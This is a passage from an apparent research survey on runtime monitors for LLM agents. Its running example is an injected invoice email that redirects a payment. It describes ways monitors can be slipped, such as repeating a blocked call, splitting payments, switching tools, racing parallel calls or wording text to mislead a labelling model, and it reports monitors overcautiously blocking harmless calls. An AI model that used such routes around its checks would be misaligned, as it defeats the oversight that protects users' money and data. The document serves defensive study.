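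Tracking labels works on a single run because it only checks whether a labelled value reached a certain argument, which is a narrower question than influence. It works only if the labels survive every step. If the same model reads the email and writes the call, nobody can trace inside the model which text produced "B", so a cautious tracker has to treat everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted. It would then also flag the habitual payment to B and every honest payment to A. CaMeL separates planning from reading to avoid this.

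Labels on values also miss influence that passes through the agent's choices. If an email determines whether the agent pays A today or next week, the account and amount may both carry clean labels. Pandey and colleagues compared six published designs against eight classes of violation. They credited CaMeL with covering five and FIDES with seven, one of them only with false alarms. None of the designs covered the class that requires comparing runs. These counts are upper limits because the researchers read the designs but did not run the systems.

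Before each tool call, PACE, a 2026 system by Li and colleagues, freezes the arguments and matches them against a record of where earlier values came from. It then looks for a path from an untrusted or secret source to an unsafe effect, and separately checks whether the user's authenticated request covers that effect. On eight benchmarks with three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. The agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points.

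The certified version has the strongest guarantee, but it is not the version that was tested. It must keep every such path blocked, so if a deployment classed payments as unsafe, an amount copied from an emailed invoice would be enough to block one. The tested version can restore a blocked call that the user's request authorises, which may lose the separation. Its search for copied secrets recognises a fixed list of encodings but misses paraphrases and translations. Li and colleagues describe noninterference as a standard for comparison, not as something PACE achieves.

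### Running the agent again

The other approach is to produce a second run for comparison. *MELON*, as *MetaPI* (2026) describes it, does this after every response from the model:

1. It removes the system prompt and the user's task from the model's input.
2. It presents all the tool outputs so far as the contents of a file, with a fixed instruction to act on anything found there.
3. It runs the same model on this input and stores a signature of each resulting call.
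4. It raises an alarm if the call that the agent actually proposed is similar enough to a stored one.

The reasoning is that a call which appears even without the user's task must come from the tool outputs. In the invoice example, the masked run would probably also produce pay(B, 4,800 euros), so MELON would flag the payment. But honest invoices also request payment, and a masked run that acts on everything in the inbox would pay them too. The method therefore seems badly suited to agents whose job is to carry out requests they receive. It may also miss an injection that works only in combination with the user's task.

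Noninterference is defined by keeping the trusted task fixed and varying the untrusted text. MELON does the reverse, removing the task and keeping the text. Newer systems are closer to the definition. According to *DriftNet* (2026), AttriGuard re-runs the agent with weakened versions of what it read to test whether untrusted content caused the call. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines both ideas in four conditions, with the user's task either kept or masked and the tool output either original or cleaned.

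Each additional run requires more computation. MELON needs one extra model run per step, which roughly doubles the number of runs. AgentSentry replays each condition up to $K$ times, so with $K=3$ a single step can take twelve replays, although it may reuse equivalent results. When the model acts partly at random, a single pair of runs provides little evidence, and more repetitions provide better evidence. The replays must also have no side effects, or the test could pay the fraudster. As *DriftNet* notes, these defences need control of the live agent, so an investigator who has only a log can't use them.

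A designer can sometimes avoid the question. Pandey and colleagues point out that an output generated only from authorised information can't depend on anything else. The invoice application could use the supplier's number to take the account directly from the register, and never let the model write that argument. The account number in the email then couldn't end up in the payment.

### Lost, reordered and corrupted events

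The verdicts so far depend on the trace accurately recording what happened. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies what happens when the channel between system and monitor is unreliable, as when messages from a Mars rover arrive out of order. It defines four basic faults, which the last column below applies to the invoice rule.

| Fault | Effect on the log | Possible result for the invoice rule |
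|---|---|---|
| Loss | An event disappears | A lost approval causes a false alarm; a lost payment hides a violation |
| Reordering | Two neighbouring events swap places | An approval given just after a payment appears to come before it, which hides a violation |
| Corruption | Another event replaces the original | A payment to B appears as one to A, which hides a violation |
| Stuttering | An event appears twice | None for the simple rule; a false alarm if each approval covers only one payment |

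Ferguson and colleagues organise the field around two questions: which properties are immune to a given fault, and for which properties a monitor's verdict remains trustworthy. The simple invoice rule is immune to stuttering because "once" means that something happened at least one time. The stricter rule, in which a payment uses up its approval, is not immune, but giving each call a unique number fixes this by letting the monitor discard duplicates. If the numbers are consecutive, the monitor can also detect most gaps in the log, though it can't recover what was in them.

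A "violated" verdict is final only if the log is correct. If the approvals system sends its events late, a monitor may report a breach that the next event disproves. A designer needs to know how late these events can arrive before letting the monitor block payments automatically.

### Several agents without a common clock

When several agents work in parallel, even a perfect log may not have a single correct order. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a workflow in which one coding agent runs tests, another checks security, and a third decides whether to merge a change. The tests pass, and the merging agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the merging agent decides before that message arrives. A central log sorted by sending time shows the failure before the merge, even though the merging agent could not have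 known about it.

Bollig's logic evaluates a rule using only the events that could have reached the deciding agent through some chain of messages. For invoices, a payment agent might check

$$@approvals\,(\neg withdrawn\;S\;approved)$$

which means "at the latest point in the approval agent's history that I can know about, the approval still stood". Each message carries a set of counters showing how much of every agent's history its sender has seen, along with the current values of the formulas. The receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig proved that the value computed this way always matches the formula's meaning, and checked the proof in the proof language Lean. For the merge rule, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

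Even with the theorem, an agent can't act on a message it hasn't received. If the finance lead withdraws an approval a second before the payment, the payment agent can follow its rule correctly and still pay. Before it pays, an agent acting alone can check the rule "never pay after learning of a withdrawal", but not the stricter rule "never pay after a withdrawal". To enforce the stricter rule, a company has to make the payment agent query the approvals system before each payment and wait for an answer, and the approvals system must not accept a withdrawal between that answer and the payment.

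## How are written rules and free text turned into formulas and events?

Before the invoice agent starts, somebody has to translate the rule "pay only accounts in the supplier register" into a formula. Then, in every run, a program has to turn messages and tool calls into the facts that the formula mentions, such as $registered(p)$. This second step is called grounding. A mistake in either step produces wrong verdicts, even if the monitor evaluates the formula perfectly. People can inspect the formula before deployment, but an error in it affects every run. The monitor uses each fact before anyone can check it, although a wrong fact may affect only one run.

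### From a manual to a formula

Companies tend to keep their rules in manuals written for people. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, convert a manual into a specification with three language model agents and one ordinary program:

1. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools. It writes LTLf formulas for the order of calls and for duties the agent must fulfil, plus restrictions on arguments.
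2. The evaluator writes test runs from the manual, with tool calls and their results, and labels each run compliant or non-compliant.
3. The ordinary program checks the specification against these runs and lists every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator revises the specification, or contests a label by citing the manual. The evaluator reviews the objection.
5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreements by going back to the manual.

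The loop ends when the specification agrees with the labels or after a maximum number of rounds. Each rule is stored with the manual sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two.

Anand and colleagues regard agreement as some evidence, not proof, that the specification matches the manual. The tests cover only the situations the evaluator thought of, and both agents may misread a sentence in the same way. For example, both could take the register rule to mean "any account in the register". The evaluator would then write tests with registered and unregistered accounts, the formula would classify them all correctly, and the loop would end without a test in which the cleaning company's invoice is paid into the caterer's account. The experiments used Claude Opus 5 for the whole loop, which makes a shared misreading more likely.

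Compliance can depend heavily on which model writes the specification. In a test domain about company operations, such as installing software, a Qwen3 agent under MENTOR's control complied in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Opus 5 had written the specification, but on only 34% when Claude Sonnet had. In a retail domain, the figures were 39% with Opus 5 and 46% with Claude Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error.

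### How accurate are the translations?

Other researchers have compared translated formulas directly with reference formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six language models on 15 free-form requirements, with five attempts at each. About 75% of the attempts were correct, but the rate for individual requirements ranged from 17% to 100%. On the hardest requirement, two models succeeded about half the time and the other four failed all 20 of their attempts, so asking the same model again would often repeat the mistake.

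Automatic checks catch only some errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Their program rejects any formula that no run can satisfy or that every run satisfies. It accepted 86% of the outputs, but only 28% of the outputs were equivalent to the reference formula. For example, $\Box(approved\to\blacklozenge pay)$ would pass because some runs satisfy it and others don't, but it requires a payment before every approval instead of an approval before every payment.

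Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one earlier evaluation accepted only the expert's intended meaning. *LTLGuard* also found that small models translate considerably better when a program restricts them to valid syntax and supplies relevant examples.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical guarantee in *ConformalNL2LTL*. Their program builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it queries a language model ten times for the next operator or fact and keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold. If several answers remain, it queries a second model and keeps those that both models support. If more than one is still left, the user chooses.

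The threshold comes from $D$ calibration tasks with known formulas. For task $i$, let $f_i$ be the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step, and let $r_i=1-f_i$. To achieve a success rate of at least $1-\alpha$, the program takes $\bar q$, the

$$\lceil (D+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } r_1,\dots,r_D$$

and keeps answers with a share of at least $1-\bar q$. With 200 tasks and a target of 95%, $\bar q$ is the 191st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the program keeps every answer that came up at least three times in ten. A new task of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so all its correct symbols reach the threshold at least 95% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the user chooses correctly when asked.

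Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the program on robot delivery tasks, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on other kinds, such as sending data or answering a person's question.

| Target success rate | Delivery tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

The program asked the user for help on at most 4% of the delivery tasks and 6% of the others. The drop in the last column matters for companies because few have 200 rules of their own with known formulas to calibrate on. The guarantee applies to each rule separately, so if a policy has 20 rules and each translation has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole policy has only a 36% chance of being right.

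Most of the mistakes were misplaced parentheses. For the instruction "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model wrote

$$\Diamond(monument_3\land photo)\land\Box\,monument_3$$

This requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The correct formula puts "always" inside the parentheses, so that the robot has to stay only after it arrives:

$$\Diamond(monument_3\land photo\land\Box\,monument_3)$$

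### Do people read and write the formulas correctly?

One remedy is to have an expert write or check the formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students from a university logic course and researchers who had worked with LTL.

| Group | Wrong when writing LTL from English | Wrong when explaining LTL in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
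| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the rule $pay\to\blacklozenge approved$ applies only to the first event of a run. The invoice agent's first event is a message, so the monitor would never report a payment. When reading formulas, half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 confused "until" with "weak until". This mistake would lead someone to read $\neg pay\;U\;confirm$ as only forbidding payment before confirmation, and to miss that it also requires confirmation to happen.

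People made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. Yang, Raman and colleagues use this difference for household robots in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A person states a constraint in English, a language model translates it into a formula, and an expert checks the formula before the monitor uses it. This seems better than having the expert write the formula, but even the researchers misread 15% of formulas.

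Example runs could help because people can judge them without knowing formal logic. A finance manager who sees the cleaning company's invoice paid into the caterer's account will know that the payment is wrong. A program can find useful examples by comparing two models' translations of the same sentence. If the translations are $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, they disagree on any run that satisfies $\varphi_1\land\neg\varphi_2$ or $\neg\varphi_1\land\varphi_2$, and the manager can decide which is right. If no such run exists, the translations are equivalent, though both may still be wrong.

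### A specification for every instruction

A company can review its manual once, but users keep giving new instructions, so *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives a new specification from each instruction. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to transfer 500 dollars to Alice if the balance exceeds 1,000 dollars.

1. A language model writes the goal in Prolog, a logic programming language. The goal is a money transfer with a recipient, an amount, a threshold and a label for the balance check.
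2. A Prolog interpreter checks the syntax. If it finds an error, the model gets up to three more attempts.
3. A stronger model divides the goal into steps, each with a condition that must hold before it and a fact that becomes true after it. Checking the balance makes the balance known. The transfer requires a known balance and the user's confirmation.
4. The same model lists risky pieces of text, such as a command that deletes files, which lead the verifier to reject a call or ask for consent.
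5. During the run, the verifier compares each proposed call with the steps and the risky text.

If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the verifier prompts it to check the balance. But the printed steps require the balance to be known and omit the user's condition that it exceed 1,000 dollars. With 600 dollars in the account, the verifier would allow the transfer as soon as the user confirmed it. The syntax check can't detect this error because the steps are valid Prolog.

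RefineAct reduced the share of 144 simulated tasks with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. The share fell less for finance tasks, from 74% to 47%. Batole and colleagues suggest that the translation may miss conditions when authorisation takes several steps. They acknowledge that if a specification misstates the user's intent, the verifier enforces the specification, "not the user's actual goal".

RefineAct writes the specification before the agent reads any emails, so a fraudulent email can't change it. But the specification covers only what the user asked for. The request "Settle today's invoices" doesn't mention the register, so the designer of the invoice agent would have to add the developer's rule separately and give it a higher rank.

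### From text and tool calls to facts

The hardest facts to obtain are about what a message means. A program that labels each email in isolation can't tell whether Kariyappa and Suh's example email about a release date contains an instruction, because that depends on whether the user asked for a summary or a reply.

The right label can also change after the email arrives. Suppose the user asks for a summary at nine and writes "now answer them" at ten. Part of the email then becomes an instruction, although its text hasn't changed. The monitor has to relabel the stored email and record the instruction as issued at ten.

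Most facts about tool calls are much easier to obtain. Designers have three main methods:

| Method | Good use | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read named fields from a typed tool schema | The account and amount in pay(B, 4,800 euros) | Treating two spellings of one account as different accounts |
| Search for keywords or patterns | Known dangerous commands | Finding "approved" in "not yet approved" |
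| Have a language model choose a label | A supplier's free-text reply | Misunderstanding the text, or following instructions hidden in it |

With a typed schema, the program only has to copy values, but the values still need a common format. MENTOR ignores capitalization and removes spaces only at the ends of a value, so an international account number printed in groups of four would not match the same number stored without spaces. Types also help little if a tool is too general. A tool that runs any command has a single text field, and that text could include a command to make a payment.

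The program must also distinguish a call from its result. "The agent is trying to pay B" is known before the call, but "the bank accepted the payment" only afterwards. If each payment uses up an approval, a monitor that counts attempts as payments will raise a false alarm when the agent retries after a bank error.

Keyword rules take little compute and are predictable. Kekatos and colleagues used them to assign types to the calls in their AgentDojo log. They work best where the wording hardly varies, as in commands.

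MENTOR uses a language model only to interpret free text, restricts what the model can write, and leaves the remaining steps to an ordinary program. Before the first tool call, the model turns the user's task into a structured request, such as a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago with no urgent reason. The specification fixes the fields and explains how to fill each one. For free-text tool results, the model chooses one label from a short list, or none.

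With a poor labelling model, a monitored agent can comply less often than it would with no monitor. In one test domain, a Qwen3 agent under MENTOR complied in three runs out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labelling model, but on only 2% to 7% with five open-weight models without special training. Without any monitor, the same agent complied in five runs out of five, a stricter test, on 33% of tasks. In the retail domain the labelling model made little difference, perhaps because fewer rules there depended on free text. With a small open-weight labelling model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the agent reached 68% in the first domain. Such a model is cheap to run but can learn GPT-4.1's mistakes.

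The labelling model may read the attacker's email. A fixed list of labels prevents the email from creating a new kind of fact, but the email can still cause the model to choose the wrong label. Facts that permit an action should therefore come from a channel that outsiders can't write to, as the finance lead's approval does.

### Monitoring data protection rules

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, follow this principle in a monitor for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They reuse existing logic tools, and their main contribution is an observation model that defines how a conversation becomes a trace of typed events. Each event is a user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent or erasure. The monitor labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of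 birth, and the purposes it serves. A table in the policy links each tool to a purpose, and the monitor adds any other purpose stated in the request.

The monitor checks four rules:

| Principle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Consent | Process personal data for a purpose only after consent for that purpose, unless the policy exempts it |
| Purpose limitation | Use data only for purposes that the policy declares |
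| Data minimisation | Give a tool only the categories of data that its purposes need |
| Erasure | Never disclose a person's data after recording their erasure request |

If a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor doesn't record consent, because only the application's own consent system can create that event. But it does treat a clear request for deletion in a message as an erasure. This difference makes sense because consent allows more processing and erasure allows less, so a false claim of consent could expose someone's data, while a mistaken erasure mostly causes inconvenience. The invoice agent could likewise accept "don't pay this supplier" from an ordinary message but require "pay B" to come from the approvals system.

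Kahani and colleagues tested four agents, for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts. They ran 400 attack conversations against each, with GPT-4o-mini set up not to refuse requests. Without a monitor, some types of attack succeeded every time. With perfect labels, the monitor blocked every violation and raised no alarms in 100 harmless conversations per agent. They note that this tests the logic and doesn't guarantee the same result in deployment. Two other implementations of the rules, one in MonPoly, gave the same results on every trace they compared.

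Randomly removing data categories from the monitor's view made it miss violations. With 10% removed, it missed up to 12% of the violations of some rules, and with 50% removed, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong categories at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations. The monitor still caught every violation of the purpose limitation rule when categories were removed, but only because that rule uses purposes, which the test left intact.

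The meaning of the law can be unclear even when a label is correct. A separate language model, using the text of the GDPR, agreed with Kahani and colleagues' test on 88% of the violations in a sample, but on only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower agreement on consent to ambiguity about when a new use of a customer support channel requires it.

### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a program labels each event correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong label in a trace of 50 events is

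$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

or about 39%. To bring this below 1%, the program could make at most about one error in 5,000 events. It is easier to reduce the number of events that need judgement. If typed fields supply 45 of the 50 labels without error, the chance falls to $1-0.99^5$, or about 5%.

In practice, errors are often systematic because similar texts mislead a model in similar ways. Suppose 2% of runs involve suppliers whose unusual invoice format causes half the labels to be wrong, and all other labels are right. Overall accuracy is still 99% and only about 2% of runs contain an error, but those suppliers have problems every time. A majority vote among three labels would reduce independent errors from 1% to about 0.03%, but it does little if the model makes the same mistake three times. An attacker can also search for wording that misleads the model and then reuse it.

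A wrong label doesn't always change the verdict. A missed fact has the same effect as an event lost from the log, but a labelling program can also record something that never happened. For the rule $\Box\,\forall p.\,(pay(p)\to\blacklozenge approved(p))$, some errors do much more lasting damage than others:

| Labelling error | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a payment | May hide a violation | That payment only |
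| Records a payment that never happened | May cause a false alarm | That event only |
| Misses an approval | May cause false alarms | Until the monitor records another approval for the account |
| Records an approval that nobody gave | May hide violations | For the rest of the run |

The last error is the worst, though single-use approvals and time windows limit the damage. Missed evidence matters less for "once" if the evidence is repeated, because the program needs to detect only one instance. If the agent looks up a supplier three times before paying and the program independently misses 1% of lookups, the chance of missing all three is one in a million.

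Other rules are more sensitive to labelling errors. Under $\Box(send\_outside\to\neg\blacklozenge read\_confidential)$, reading one harmless file wrongly labelled confidential blocks all later emails outside the company. If the program wrongly labels 1% of harmless files and the agent reads 50 of them, the chance of such a block is again 39%. A designer who prefers false alarms to missed violations can treat uncertain files as confidential. Kahani and colleagues similarly suggest blocking a call when its data category is ambiguous.

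### What the formal guarantee covers

Let $\sigma$ be what actually happened in a run, and $\lambda(\sigma)$ the trace of facts that the labelling program produced. A proof that the monitor is correct guarantees only that its verdict on whether $\lambda(\sigma)$ satisfies the formula φ is right. It doesn't guarantee that φ expresses the company's rule or that $\lambda(\sigma)$ describes the run correctly. The chance of a wrong verdict on the rule itself is therefore at most

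$$P(\varphi\text{ misstates the rule for this run})+P(\text{labelling errors change the verdict})$$

Yang and colleagues explicitly state a similar assumption. They say their monitor can detect any violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions" and a perfect model of how actions change the world.

The labelling term can be very small for the invoice agent's register rule, because the account numbers come from typed fields and the approvals from the company's own system. It is much larger for a rule that depends on whether an email contains an instruction, because a model has to interpret text that an attacker may have written. The model's error rate on ordinary emails may be far lower than its error rate on an attacker's emails.

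## What happens when the monitor can block or redirect the agent?

If the monitor checks the payment to account B before the tool runs, it can block the 4,800-euro transfer. The agent still has invoices to settle, and what it does next depends heavily on what the monitor sends back.

### Where a monitor can sit

Most monitors sit between the model and its tools. The application holds each proposed call and runs the tool only if the monitor permits the call. This works with any model, including those available only through a provider's servers.

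A monitor can also block a forbidden call while the model is writing it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. Whoever runs the model can set a token's probability to zero so that the model cannot finish the call. Commercial providers don't expose the full distribution, so this works mainly with open-weight models.

A monitor at the protocol layer intercepts messages in a shared format, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. One monitor can cover tools from many suppliers, but it misses whatever the agent does through a local function.

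Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes points where software can only observe an event from points where it can hold an operation until a decision arrives. Ferrando proves that no unsafe effect occurs if every effect passes through a point that can hold operations, checks and effects happen one at a time, a mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe call, and a rejection or monitor failure blocks the call. An invoice agent could easily violate the one-at-a-time condition. Suppose the finance lead has approved one payment to B, and the agent sends two identical payments in parallel. If the monitor checks both before either completes, it will allow both.

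### Possible responses to the fraudulent payment

| Response | What happens to pay(B, 4,800 euros) | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It goes through | Nothing |
| Warn | It goes through, in some systems only on a second attempt | A warning |
| Block | It does not run | An error |
| Advise | It does not run | A reason and a permitted next step |
| Repair | It runs with a corrected argument | The result of the corrected call |
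| End the run | It does not run | Nothing, because the agent stops |

Suppose the monitor blocks payment of the fraudulent invoice, the fourth of twenty, without giving a reason. The agent has to guess what went wrong. It may repeat the call, split the amount into two payments of 2,400 euros, or try another tool, such as one that schedules transfers. The register rule also rejects the two smaller payments, because it checks the account rather than the amount. It rejects the scheduled transfer only if the designer classified the scheduling tool as a payment tool.

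With advice, the agent learns that B is not in the register and that it can request the finance lead's approval or continue with the next invoice. It sends the request and pays the other sixteen invoices. If the finance lead phones the supplier and discovers the fraud, she does not approve the payment to B, and it stays blocked.

Ending the run also protects the money, but it leaves sixteen legitimate invoices unpaid. If the agent had paid the third invoice but not yet entered it in the ledger, the books are wrong as well. A fraudster could stop the company's payments every morning with a single email.

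The monitor could repair this call using account A from the register, but if the fraudster invented the whole invoice, the repaired call sends the real supplier 4,800 euros that the company doesn't owe. Repair also makes mistakes in the specification more dangerous, because a wrong rule can make the agent do something nobody requested instead of just blocking legitimate work.

Whatever the response, the monitor must distinguish attempted payments from completed ones. The verdict "violated" is final. If the monitor counts the attempt to pay B as a payment and the application blocks every call after a violation, the agent can no longer pay anyone. Ferrando recommends a gate that checks whether the current call is permitted given what has actually happened, with a separate audit log of rejected attempts. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be a poor substitute because it would erase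 the record of registered accounts and approvals.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses under the same rules. The tasks are procedures that use harmless arithmetic tools. For example, the agent may have to fetch a list, send even and odd items to different tools and combine the results. The rules come from a correct run of each task and cover which tools the agent calls, in what order, how many times and with what arguments. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies.

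Under "block-and-warn", the monitor blocks a call that violates a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Seven models each made 360 runs per setting.

| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
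| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez write that forced termination was the worst setting for four models, but their scores show this only for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Forced termination scored below block-and-warn for every model except Qwen3.5.

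Their explanation is that a stopped agent can't recover. After a warning, a model can take the step it skipped and finish the procedure. Ending the run leaves the remaining steps undone, and missing required steps count as violations in the score. Warnings also kept models from stopping too early.

The score doesn't measure harm prevented, since a wrong call to an arithmetic tool does no harm. Block-and-warn would be dangerous for payments, because an agent could get a blocked call such as pay(B, 4,800 euros) executed by repeating it. The models rarely repeated a blocked call, but these tasks contained no attacker urging them to.

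Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a training reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model's share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The same specification can therefore help improve the agent as well as monitor it.

### Stalled agents and the value of advice

Anand and colleagues found that stalling was the most common failure when monitors blocked calls without guidance. In one task, a user requests business class on a short flight, which the company's manual forbids without an urgent reason. On this task they tried AgentSpec, a system in which each rule has a trigger event, conditions to check and an action to take. It blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but five runs ended with no flight booked, although the agent could have booked economy.

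DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance with written policies, explained its decisions. But in an airline task it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation for each. Its input included the calls that had run but not those it had blocked, so it kept giving the same explanation.

Their own system, MENTOR, works out what the agent could do next. It turns the LTLf rules into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result. Each position records the requirements that remain. At the agent's turn, a program marks two kinds of call:

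- Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable.
- Progressing calls bring an unfinished duty closer to completion.

The agent may make any safe call, even one that makes no progress. The analysis takes the form of a game because the agent doesn't control the results of its calls. Suppose an agent that reserves funds must then pay, and may pay only if a fraud check comes back clear. If the agent reserves funds first and the check doesn't come back clear, it can't obey both rules. In the usual analysis of such games, reserving first is therefore unsafe, even though the check might come back clear.

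MENTOR checks a tool call's arguments separately, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions on values such as numbers and text can all hold at once. If an argument breaks a rule, the solver looks for a permitted value, such as economy class. The agent then receives the relevant sentence from the manual and a specific call it could make instead.

MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing while a duty is open, though only up to a preset number of calls. If the invoice agent's duty were "pay every invoice", the agent could neither pay the fraudulent one nor finish, so the designer has to write the duty as "pay or reject every invoice".

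Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on several benchmarks that check for both forbidden and required steps. The table shows the share of runs that passed in four domains with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Domain | No monitor | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | MENTOR, advice as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 71% | 34% | 80% |
| Game hospital | 48% | 54% | 47% | 78% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 31% | 53% |
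| Airline | 46% | 51% | 37% | 75% |

DynaGuard never did better than having no monitor in these tests, and it did clearly worse in company operations and the airline domain. MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec did not hold in company operations with the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where AgentSpec passed 84% of runs and MENTOR 79%. MENTOR also helped proprietary models. GPT-5.4 mini passed all five of its runs on 61% of airline tasks with MENTOR's advice and 34% without it.

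The time per call barely changed, and labelling free text with GPT-4.1 cost about 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task. MENTOR acts only on tool calls, so it can't correct what the agent tells a person. This kind of guidance would work for an invoice agent only if the agent requested approval through a tool.

### Changing what the model can write

A monitor's advice helps only if the model follows it. In one hospital task, Llama 3.1 8B tried to give a patient milk without first checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and named the inventory check as the next step, but the agent repeated the blocked call and tried others until the run ended with the patient untreated.

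MENTOR's other version works on the tokens themselves. If the model gives the next token $t$ probability $p(t)$, the shield changes it to

$$\tilde p(t)\propto\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t \text{ leads only to unsafe calls}\\ p(t)+\eta\,b_t & \text{if } t \text{ continues a progressing call}\\ p(t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is 0.5 and $b_t$ is a counter that starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make that call. Suppose a progressing call begins with a token to which the model gives 2%, and nothing is masked. The boost raises this to $0.52/1.5$, or about 35%. If the agent ignores the call once, the next boost raises it to $1.02/2$, or 51%. With this version, Llama 3.1 checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

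Changing tokens did not work better overall than text advice. On AgentOrca, a separate benchmark with a bank and a healthcare domain, text advice outperformed the token version for all four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1. The token version also led to more calls. In retail, Qwen3-8B proposed an average of 12.4 calls per task with the token version, compared with 6.2 with text advice and 3.7 with no monitor.

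Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each complete call before releasing it. Its rule language has forms such as "before" and "after", and can refer to the results of earlier calls. Part of the register rule could read

```
before(pay(account=p), True, f:lookup(supplier=.*), output(f) == p)
```

which requires an earlier lookup that returned the account in the payment. For each call, Agent-C follows these steps:

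1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and a program checks their types.
2. Agent-C reads any other data that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into first-order logic, and an SMT solver checks whether any continuation could satisfy them together.
4. If none could, Agent-C discards the call back to the tool's name and the model writes again. With a closed model, it has to send the whole prompt again.
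5. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error that the model sees at its next step.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer who contacts a retailer or an airline. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. "Completed" below means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

| Domain and model | Runs within the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without → with Agent-C |
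|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |

Enforcement didn't reduce task success in these tests, and the weakest model gained the most. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 79% of airline runs, but it completed slightly more tasks than with Agent-C (39% against 36%).

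Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wants something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29% of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any of them.

Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on ordinary tasks with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds instead of 333. Rewriting only the faulty part of a call, instead of sending the whole prompt again, reduced Qwen3-8B's average output on retail tasks from 600 tokens per agent invocation to 359.

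### What is 100% conformance relative to?

Agent-C's perfect score follows largely from its design. If the solver rejects every call that breaks the rules and the program never runs a rejected call, no completed run can contain a forbidden call. Kamath and colleagues prove this, so the experiment mainly tests whether the software works as intended.

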